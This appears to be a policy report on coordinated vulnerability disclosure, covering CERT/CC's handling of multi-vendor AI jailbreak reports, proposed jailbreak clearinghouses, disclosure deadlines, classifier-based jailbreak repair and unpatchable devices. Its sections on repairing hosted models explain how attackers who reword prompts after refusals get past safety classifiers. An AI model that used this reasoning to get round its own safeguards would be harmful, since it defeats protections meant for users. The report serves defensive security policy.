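| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 days | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | No entry |

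X, whose chatbot is Grok, had a third as much time as the first five companies. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the note has no notification date for Microsoft.

According to the note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. Other companies may have answered privately, as OpenAI apparently did in the first case, but readers cannot tell which services had been fixed when the note came out.

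DeepSeek's response shows how poorly a status designed for device flaws can fit a jailbreak. The note's main text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but its vendor section marks the company as "not affected" by Kuszmar's and "unknown" for Liddle's. DeepSeek argued that the model had invented the apparent internal settings in the example, and that the case was "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture. It disputed the classification but did not deny that the safeguards had failed. A VEX statement would have required a reason why attackers could not use the flaw, and DeepSeek's argument did not provide one. For AI reports, a coordinator should ask separately whether the technique works on the company's model and whether the company considers it a vulnerability.

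CERT/CC could reach competing developers in several countries and publish even though most had made no recorded statement, but it could not make them explain what they had fixed.

### Two proposals for a central coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. Someone who finds a flaw would send the centre one standard report, and the centre would forward it to everyone able to help. Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper lists the possible recipients as data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

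The range of recipients matters because the developer cannot always act fastest. If a modified open-weight model produces illegal images, the website hosting the file can take it down, whereas the original developer has no control over that copy. The maker of an app that uses the model may be able to switch to another one the same day.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower clearinghouse for jailbreaks, with four functions:

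- It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
- It would grade them against a common standard that all the leading developers had helped to write, with outside specialists to judge the model's answers.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same moment, set a limited embargo and help the developers share their repairs.
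- It would help finders publish with credit, pay them from a bounty that the developers fund, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

Notifying every company at once would have avoided the 33-day gap between when the first companies and X were told in CERT/CC's second case. The published repair times would also have added information missing from that note. A company would find it harder to hide that it had ignored reports if its figures appeared beside its competitors'.

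Longpre and Appel want to let finders report to developers anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. Checking identities makes it harder for a criminal to join the programme to learn about jailbreaks, but it would deter some people with useful warnings, such as an employee who fears dismissal. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only for payment or access to other people's findings.

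Part of this system already exists. FLARE-AI can send its reports to VINCE, where CERT/CC's experts and the institute's AI team review them and, if they see a need, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny, who works at that institute, advised the FLARE-AI project and co-wrote the paper that proposes the centre, so her support for the approach is not neutral. A new body would be most useful where CERT/CC lacked power in 2025. Developers would have to promise in advance to acknowledge reports, state whether their models are affected and say when they have fixed them.

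### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers already have a private arrangement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out in March 2025. Members may voluntarily tell one another about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

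The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives. These include testing its models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents, but not warning a developer outside the group.

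The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these have helped improve their models. It does not give the number of jailbreaks shared, the time members took to act on them or an example of an attack that the exchange prevented. The May brief calls the first year's results promising but also has no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. The Forum could do this without revealing any technique, for example by publishing the number of jailbreaks shared each quarter and the proportion that worked on a second company's model.

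Forum members run five of the eight services named in CERT/CC's second case, which gives a rough idea of the agreement's reach. The other three, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, are outside the group, so a warning shared only among members would have left their users unprotected. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

It defends the narrow membership and scope as a way to keep the exchange useful. It argues that a vague mandate produces a flood of reports without context, while the people who most need a warning may still not get it. That is a reason not to send every complaint about a chatbot to every developer. It is a weaker reason not to report a confirmed jailbreak to a non-member whose model is affected, because the recipient is obvious and needs the warning.

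### Objections to a shared clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models before anyone had fixed them, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to host shared data for training classifiers would make the collection larger and longer-lived.

The coordinator could reduce the danger by encrypting each report for its recipients, deleting the working prompts after the repairs and never storing complete harmful answers. It would still need the prompts while it tested other models. Deletion also offers less protection when a jailbreak works on open-weight models, because a copy stolen beforehand would still work on them. But Forum members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, and finders keep their own on personal computers. A well-guarded central store might be safer than these many informal collections.

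Competition law is also a concern, because companies that meet to discuss a jailbreak could drift into discussing release dates or agree to hold back a product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance, and its limits on use support that claim. A neutral coordinator could avoid much of the contact between companies by dealing with each one separately. It would still have to propose a common publication date for the flaw, but it could leave product plans out of the discussion. Its openness to smaller developers would also answer the complaint that the biggest companies keep security warnings from their competitors.

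Some developers would not join. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at more than a third of AI vendors, which makes it hard for a coordinator to warn them confidentially. Developers in rival countries might also distrust a body based in the United States, though CERT/CC's experience is mildly encouraging because the only company with a recorded statement in CERT/CC's second case was Chinese.

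Informing outsiders also carries a risk, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on its competitors' models too, and the warning would give the developer a way to attack them. The coordinator could first tell the developer only the type of harm and which of its models is affected, then send the full prompt once the developer accepted the embargo. If the developer refused, the coordinator would have to choose between leaving that developer's users exposed and trusting it with a prompt that may still work on other companies' models. The coordinator could wait until the other developers had fixed their models and then send the prompt without conditions.

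The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to legal penalties or triggers a duty to report to a regulator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to notify governments at the same time as developers, which could discourage companies from sharing. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by separating the sharing of flaws from any duty to report actual incidents, as the Forum recommends.

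A clearinghouse also needs funding. CERT/CC's notes are marked "Sponsored by CISA", so its work depends partly on a government budget. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers fund the clearinghouse's bounty. A developer that disliked its grades could then threaten to withdraw its money, and one that never paid would still benefit, because withholding warnings from it would harm its users. Fixing contributions for several years would weaken the threat, particularly if developers had no say in individual grades, but it would not solve the problem of companies that decline to pay. Public money could solve that problem, and federal initiatives in the United States have called for a government clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

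## Setting the publication deadline and delivering the fix

Once the affected makers know about the hidden password, somebody has to decide when to tell the public. Many finders and coordinators set a deadline when they report a flaw and publish when it expires, even if the maker isn't ready.

### Why makers get a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by the Carnegie Mellon University economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models this choice with a planner who wants to minimise the cost to society and a vendor that wants to minimise its own. The planner weighs users' exposure before the fix against the extra attacks that publication brings. Left alone, the vendor typically releases the fix later than would be best for society, because its users bear much of the harm. The planner can speed up the fix by shortening the time before publication.

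A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a repair taking t days costs the maker K/t, because hurrying is expensive, and that users lose L for every day the flaw stays open. The total cost is:

K/t + L × t

This is lowest when t = √(K/L), say 45 days. A maker that bears only a share s of its users' losses would instead choose t = √(K/(sL)). If it bears a quarter of the losses, it would take twice as long, or 90 days.

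Suppose the finder publishes on day 45 and users' daily losses at least quadruple. The maker's quarter share is then at least as large as the full daily loss was before, so the maker no longer saves money by waiting beyond day 45. But the threat of publication works only if the maker can finish the fix by then. If careful testing takes 60 days, users face 15 days of heavier attacks with no fix.

In the economists' model, a longer wait does not always produce a better fix, though vendors can object that a rushed fix will be a bad one.

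Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested for the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records of real cases from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a fix on any given day, disclosure would raise it to about 5%, and the chance of a fix within 30 days would rise from 45% to 79%.

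The flaws disclosed early were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, such as being easier to fix. The data also come from the early 2000s and mostly concern ordinary software. They measure how fast vendors worked, not whether users suffered fewer attacks.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, offers more recent evidence. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publication, and in February 2015 added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws reported under those terms within 90 days, and another 238 in the grace period. About one fix in eight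 arrived in the grace period, which suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline.

Some of this speed may come from vendors delaying fixes for bugs that other finders reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

### Current deadlines

| Who sets the deadline | Normal deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Extra time |
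|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | May be earlier | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days if a fix is nearly ready |
| Anthropic, for reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | 14 days if the vendor is making progress, 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
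| OpenAI | None | May publish | Open-ended |

CERT/CC has used a 45-day disclosure deadline since October 2000. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls this a tough deadline for a large organisation and argues that a shorter one would not realistically help. The 45 days start with the initial report or, in CERT/CC's guidance for vendors, with its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a company can't gain time by ignoring the email.

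CISA coordinates reports about industrial control systems, connected devices and medical devices, according to AFCEA's *CISA’s Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. It has long reserved the right to publish after 45 days if a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule. In a joint guide, CISA and other agencies tell suppliers to aim to acknowledge a report within two to three business days. The checklist in SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* does not specify a number of days for the repair.

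Treck's customers faced a delay because they had to build their supplier's fix into their own firmware. In July 2025, Project Zero changed its practice to address this kind of delay, which Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the names of the vendor and product and the dates of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. A doorbell maker that uses the named component can then ask its supplier about the fix.

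Willis expected the early notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws, and accepted that they would be a nuisance for vendors with no downstream companies. The team judged that knowing a flaw exists somewhere in a complex product helps an attacker little.

Project Zero will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic announced a cut to its own deadline on 16 November in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If the maintainer of an open-source project has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix appears before publishing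 full technical details.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argues that AI will find more bugs of greater complexity, which may need more time and closer collaboration. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the vendor's consent before publication, but it allows the company to publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor can't be reached or has not acted diligently. This flexibility helps small projects with hard problems, but it leaves slow vendors without a deadline.

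Both AI developers wrote these rules for flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic will soon give others 30 days to fix a serious flaw, but its May 2026 bounty terms set no limit on how long a finder must wait for the company's permission to publish.

### Repair, installation and attack

A publication deadline mainly pressures vendors to shorten the repair time, which runs from the report to the release of a fix. Users also remain exposed during the installation time, which runs from the release until their particular device has the fix. The attack time runs from publication until somebody uses the flaw.

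Google Project Zero's 2026 figures, up to 3 November, list repair times for 57 reports, with a median of 42 days. Only 19 repairs took 30 days or less, and three took more than 90. Another six flaws had passed the deadline without a fix. The median probably understates how long vendors take, because 44 recent reports were still open and the slowest of those repairs will be counted last.

How long a fix takes depends heavily on the type of product. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needed 7 to 31 days, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, needed 84 to 101. In 2023 Google made an exception to its deadline for four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, which connect phones to the mobile network, and disclosed them after 136 to 174 days.

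Installation times are harder to measure. Project Zero tries to record the first date on which a user's device received each fix, but it has that date for only 11 of the 57. All 11 reached a user on the day of release, and they came from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which deliver updates directly. The date is unknown for every flaw in Samsung's and Imagination's products.

The date on which the first device is protected is a poor guide to when the last one will be. Suppose a million cameras need an update, and each month owners install it on 20% of the cameras that still lack it. After n months, 1,000,000 × 0.8ⁿ cameras remain exposed.

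| Months after the fix | Cameras still exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 512,000 |
| 6 | about 262,000 |
| 12 | about 69,000 |

If the finder publishes the details 30 days after the fix, four in five cameras are still vulnerable when attackers read about the flaw. The number probably falls more slowly after that, because the keenest owners update first and some cameras will never get a fix. Automatic updates help far more than another month of secrecy. If 80% of the remaining cameras updated each month, only 64 in a million would still be vulnerable after six months.

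Attackers can exploit a flaw much faster than owners install the fix. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. In February 2026, attackers began using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At the camera owners' pace, about 3% of devices would have had a fix after four days.

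Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. A maker can't tell in advance whether attackers will exploit a flaw in its product, although a flaw that is easy to reach from the internet is more likely to be attacked.

### Whether 90 days can survive AI

A 90-day deadline made sense if a flaw was likely to stay secret for 90 days. Anthropic argues that the deadline should be shorter because AI has made it more likely that two people will find the same flaw independently, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change.

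Vulnerability discovery has accelerated. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains 17,223 new CVE entries for November 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. Google's count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, while Epoch AI's rose from 4,275 to 12,252.

The number of serious flaws published also rose. In July, 21 major software and hardware organisations published about 2,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That was around five times the monthly record before Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to better tools but cautions that more people may also be looking. The figures cover only publications, so they don't measure how often two people found the same flaw.

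The danger of rediscovery depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaw, which nobody has measured well. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any day, the chance over 90 days is 8.6%, and a 30-day limit would reduce it to 3%. At 0.5% a day, the figures are 36% and 14%. A shorter deadline is therefore much more useful if AI has raised the daily chance, but only if the fix also arrives sooner.

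Attacks have increased more slowly than disclosures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 11 to 18. Zero-days, which attackers use before the vendor knows about them, rose from 8 to 11 a month.

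The rest of the increase, about four a month, came from flaws that vendors had already fixed and disclosed. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a product and work out what the fix changed. A shorter deadline wouldn't help with that and could make it worse, since owners would have to install more updates in less time.

Vendors are also struggling to keep up with reports. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Some of the other reports were too recent for a fix, and 3,225 had gone directly to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be wrong. The backlog is still large. VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, expects other researchers using AI to rediscover many of the flaws in Anthropic's queue, and worries that attackers will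 too.

Ninety days probably won't remain the standard for large software companies, since two of the most active finders of vulnerabilities have already scheduled when they will stop using it. Companies with good engineers, AI tools for writing fixes and automatic updates can work faster than they do now. For connected devices, a uniform 30-day limit would be a mistake. Only a third of Project Zero's listed repairs were finished within 30 days, and a camera maker may have to wait for a chip supplier before it can start its own testing. According to IT之家, Anthropic has allowed for some of these cases and will negotiate longer schedules for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

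A device maker could have 30 days to publish a temporary protection, such as instructions for blocking remote access, and longer to release new firmware if the maker shows regular progress. Owners could then use the temporary protection while they wait for the firmware.

### Repairing a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model does not have to wait for users to install a fix, but the fix is less certain to work. A camera maker can permanently disable the hidden password by deleting it. An AI provider usually trains a safety classifier on examples of the jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but a classifier is a statistical filter and will miss some attempts.

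Suppose that 1% of attempts still get through and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Reducing the pass rate to 0.1% would lower an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it back to 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. If the classifier always blocks 99 out of 100 wordings and always misses the other one, an attacker who repeats a blocked wording will never succeed, while one who changes the wording after each refusal learns from the failures and may have a better than 63% chance of success. FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that, for some models, expertise let attackers find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

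Account bans help the provider. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success on that account falls to just under 10%. The attacker would need ten accounts to make 100 attempts, and opening each new one takes time or money and may leave clues that link it to the others. Bans work badly if accounts are free and anonymous. They can also lock out the finder who is testing the repair, so the provider should exempt approved test accounts.

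A provider can make its classifier stricter, but it will then refuse more harmless requests. For example, if a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, a classifier that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that stopped five more dangerous requests but doubled the number of harmless requests blocked would refuse another 50,000 harmless requests each day. That trade-off could be reasonable for preventing help with a pathogen but unreasonable for blocking a database attack from a common tutorial. The provider should measure both error rates before and after a repair, because a classifier that refuses everything would also pass a test for jailbreaks.

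### How quickly AI developers repair jailbreaks

There is little public evidence on how long AI developers take to fix jailbreaks. CERT/CC's notes show only that OpenAI took at most 45 days to fix the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak, and they give no repair times for the jailbreaks that affected several companies. This is too little data to calculate a median for AI developers like the one for Project Zero's reports.

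FAR.AI's comparison suggests that technical difficulty is not the main cause of delay. In July 2026, it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using software that combined known techniques in new ways. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. For the two that withstood the tests, it estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak.

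Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against, so the slower developers could have copied existing methods. FAR.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes a minimum standard for safeguards, but it tested all four models under the same conditions. It also warns that the two stronger models withstood the attacks it tried but might not withstand others.

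### Retesting later versions

A repaired jailbreak can return when the provider changes the model. The new version may decode a disguised request that the old one could not, or a classifier trained to recognise the old model's style of answer may miss the new model's. Newer models are not always safer. In the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security company F5 maintains, GPT-5.5 entered with a score of 65.35, far below GPT-5.4's best result.

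A listed model's score can also fall between editions. One of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models dropped from 92.37 to 77.58, probably because the testers had changed their attacks. If so, a provider would need to repeat its tests even when its product stays the same.

The provider can keep every confirmed jailbreak, along with reworded versions, in a protected test set and run the set before it releases a new model or classifier. It needs many more attempts than the finder's 20. About 380 attempts without a success would bring the top of the 95% interval for the success rate down to 1%. Software can run that many in minutes, but the result applies only to the wordings in the test set.

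### A proposed timetable for hosted models

The following timetable is a proposal that no body has adopted. It combines the device deadlines with the faster delivery of fixes that a hosted model allows, and it runs from the day the provider receives the report.

| Time limit | What the provider does | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 business days | A named employee acknowledges the report | Matches the target in the agencies' joint guide |
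| 7 days | Staff reproduce and grade the jailbreak, search the logs for misuse and, if it is severe, switch on a temporary block | Google and Anthropic use seven days for flaws under attack |
| 14 days | Staff warn a coordinator and any developers whose models may share the flaw | Gives the other developers a month before publication |
| 30 days | A tested repair replaces the temporary block | Users have nothing to install |
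| 45 days | The provider publishes a summary, whether or not the repair works | Leaves two weeks to look for variants |
| Before each new version | Staff repeat the tests | A repair may not carry over |

The provider could ask for one 14-day extension if it explained the reason to the finder and had a temporary block in place. Google's argument that a lasting repair requires long-term training of the whole model would not justify a longer delay, because the provider can publish the result of the temporary block while it continues the training.

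The publication rule for an unrepaired jailbreak has to differ from the rule for a camera flaw. Details of an unfixed camera flaw have some defensive value because an owner can unplug the camera, but a hospital can't cut off an attacker's access to a chatbot. If the provider misses the deadline, the summary should include the name of the affected model and the fact that the jailbreak still works, but not the technique. Businesses could then move sensitive work to another model, and customers could press the provider for a repair.

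Even a bare notice could encourage attackers to search for the flaw. Project Zero's argument that such a notice gives them little help is weaker for a chatbot, because anyone can easily test one from home. The provider can reduce the risk by describing the harm broadly, for example as "help with cyberattacks", and by watching its logs more closely after publication.

The summary should contain:

- the affected model versions and products, and the kind of harm in general terms
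- the dates of the report, the acknowledgement, the temporary block and the repair
- the severity grade, with the date and the comparison models
- the success rate before and after the repair, with the number of attempts and the confidence intervals
- the change in the share of harmless requests refused
- whether the log search found misuse, and what period it covered
- credit for the finder, if the finder wants it

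The working prompts and harmful answers should stay private even after the repair, because the same wording may still work on another developer's model or on an open-weight copy. If the provider publishes nothing by day 45, the finder should be free to release a summary with the same limits.

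## Handling flaws that will not be patched

A deadline pressures a maker to finish a fix, but some devices will never get one. The flaw lasts as long as the device does, and the only choices left are to live with the flaw, shield the device or stop using it.

### Why a device stays unpatched

Some devices cannot receive new software. The medical device company Medtronic could not update two series of its MiniMed insulin pumps to fix vulnerabilities in their wireless link, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019).

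Other devices can receive updates, but nobody will write them. The maker may have gone out of business, as some of the manufacturers that used Treck's internet software had, or it may have ended support for the model. Under its *End of Life Policy*, D-Link, which makes routers and other network equipment, stops testing firmware, fixing bugs and giving technical help after a product's end-of-support date.

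A fault in the hardware can be permanent too. If the factory wrote the camera's hidden password into a chip's read-only memory, new firmware can't delete it. The maker might still work around it, for example by switching off the login page that accepts the password.

Sometimes a fix exists but installing it is dangerous. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because a hacker could have reprogrammed them. Patients kept their pacemakers, since the recall was a "corrective action" consisting of a firmware update (Fortune, 2017). The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode of 67 beats per minute, according to RAPS, an association of medical regulation professionals.

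CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* lists how often earlier updates from St. Jude Medical, the pacemakers' original maker, went wrong. The last column shows how many updates would go wrong at those rates if all 465,000 devices were updated.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update stops partway and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
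| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

If a failed update and a successful attack were equally dangerous, a patient would benefit from the update only if the chance of an attack that disabled the pacemaker was above 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. But a failed update is less dangerous because it happens in front of medical staff, while an attack could happen anywhere. Abbott also advised doctors to update patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat only where temporary pacing and a spare pacemaker generator were available. These safeguards favour the update, though the chance of an attack is much harder to estimate than the chance of a failed installation.

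Abbott and the FDA advised against precautionary removal of the pacemakers. They also advised doctors to discuss the risks of the flaw and of the update with each patient, so some patients could reasonably keep a pacemaker with a known flaw.

### Advice to owners

The mildest response is to tell owners that their device is unsafe and leave them to decide what to do. D-Link did this with a critical flaw in its old DSL gateways, which connect a home to the internet over a phone line. Attackers were already using the flaw on 27 November 2025, according to *CVE-2026-0625*, an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. D-Link said that the models confirmed to be affected had been out of support for more than five years, that it would not release a patch, and that owners should replace them.

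Even owners who saw this advice could not be sure it applied to them. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Exploit Zero-Day in Discontinued D-Link Devices* reported that firmware varied so much between models that D-Link struggled to list the vulnerable ones.

Owners also have little reason to act if the device seems to work. In April 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) warned that attackers were exploiting a different flaw to install variants of Mirai on unsupported D-Link DIR-823X routers and use them to flood websites with traffic. The owner of such a router may notice nothing, because the attack is aimed at someone else.

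### Blocking at the network

An internet provider can do more than give advice, because it knows which customer is using an infected address and can restrict that customer's connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works at a European provider with several million customers. The provider identified customers with Mirai infections using data from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines.

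Between November 2017 and April 2018 the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider moved one group into a quarantine network, which blocked all but 41 sites for things like online banking and antivirus tools. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done. A second group received the instructions only by email, and the third heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if the infection disappeared within those 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21.

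| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine accounted for only about 18 percentage points of the 92%, because three quarters of the customers who received no notice also got rid of the infection. Mirai usually stays in a device's working memory, so it disappears when someone restarts or unplugs the device. Quarantine cleaned up about two thirds of the infections that would otherwise have remained.

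The groups were small, and their 95% Wilson intervals overlap slightly, at about 80% to 97% for quarantine and 60% to 85% for no notice. A more sensitive test that also accounts for how quickly customers' devices became clean did find a difference (p = 0.036). Email had no detectable effect. Only eight of the 16 customers in the email group whom the researchers later reached by phone remembered receiving the message.

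Quarantined customers often did the right thing without understanding the problem. Three in ten ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera, but almost 40% also disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% who mentioned doing so in the email group. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later trial with 177 customers, in which the researchers asked those they could reach what they had done. Only 24% of those who received a notice had followed all five recommended steps, though 92% had followed at least one. Following all five raised the probability of a successful cleanup by 32%.

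A device can be infected again after its malware is removed, because the weakness that let the malware in remains. Çetin and colleagues infected devices in their laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Most caught Mirai again within an hour, and a router did so in under two minutes on average. But only five of 97 real customers in an earlier group had another infection in the following five months. Some may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router so that outsiders could no longer reach the device. The researchers considered several such explanations, but none fully accounted for the difference.

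*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) tested quarantine for vulnerabilities rather than infections, on customers whose servers attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got only an email and just over half of those who were not notified. Many of these servers were online only briefly, which helps explain why the last figure is so high.

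Quarantine will work less well against malware that survives a restart, and the first examples for connected devices had appeared by 2018. Quarantine also cuts off a whole household because of one device. Eighteen customers in the group of 97 complained that they could not work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the system and risks losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues suggest that many providers may not adopt quarantine until governments make them partly liable.

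### Replacement offers and recalls

A maker can also help owners replace a vulnerable device. In November 2024, D-Link announced that it would not patch a flaw that let attackers run their own code on six router models. SecurityWeek's *D-Link Warns of RCE Vulnerability in Legacy Routers* reported that two of the models had been out of support for nine years, but the other four had lost support only on 1 May. PC Perspective's *D-Link Keeps Winning, Another Six Router Models To Toss In The Garbage* (2024) reported that D-Link offered affected owners in the United States 20% off a newer model.

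The discount gives owners some reason to switch, but they still pay 80% of the price of a replacement because of a flaw in D-Link's own software. That is easier to defend for a router nine years out of support than for one that had full support six months earlier.

Medtronic went further and recalled its insulin pumps. The FDA announced the recall on 27 June 2019 and said the company would provide alternatives to an estimated 4,000 US patients. The American Hospital Association (2019) explained that someone other than the patient or a carer could connect to a pump wirelessly and change its settings or stop the insulin, which could push blood sugar dangerously high or low. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) lists every software version of several models, including the MiniMed 508, as affected, so patients with those models could not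 protect themselves by finding the same pump with different firmware.

American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks* reports that the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, although it knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. The FDA therefore acted on the risk without waiting for an incident.

Medtronic's task was much easier than a router maker's would be. It had only a few thousand US patients to reach, and their doctors could explain the problem to them. Replacing an insulin pump also doesn't require surgery, as replacing a pacemaker does. D-Link sells through shops and may not know who owns an old router.

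### Ordered removal

In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, which sit at the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside world. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, covers routers, firewalls, wireless access points and some connected devices. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or supplies security patches. State-backed attackers use such devices to get into newer systems behind them.

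The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law sets out the timetable:

| Time from the order | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Install a supported version of the software if one exists and the update won't disrupt critical work |
| 3 months | Tell CISA which devices they have from its list of high-risk models |
| 12 months | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and add all other unsupported edge devices to the inventory |
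| 18 months | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months | Have a process that finds devices and removes them before support ends |

The last step matters most in the long run because it replaces a one-off clearance with routine planning. Meanwhile, some agencies can keep a device with known flaws until August 2027.

The order exempts operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery) and services bought through the government's approved cloud marketplace. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, CISA and the White House budget office track progress, but CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline. Agencies also have to find the money for the replacements.

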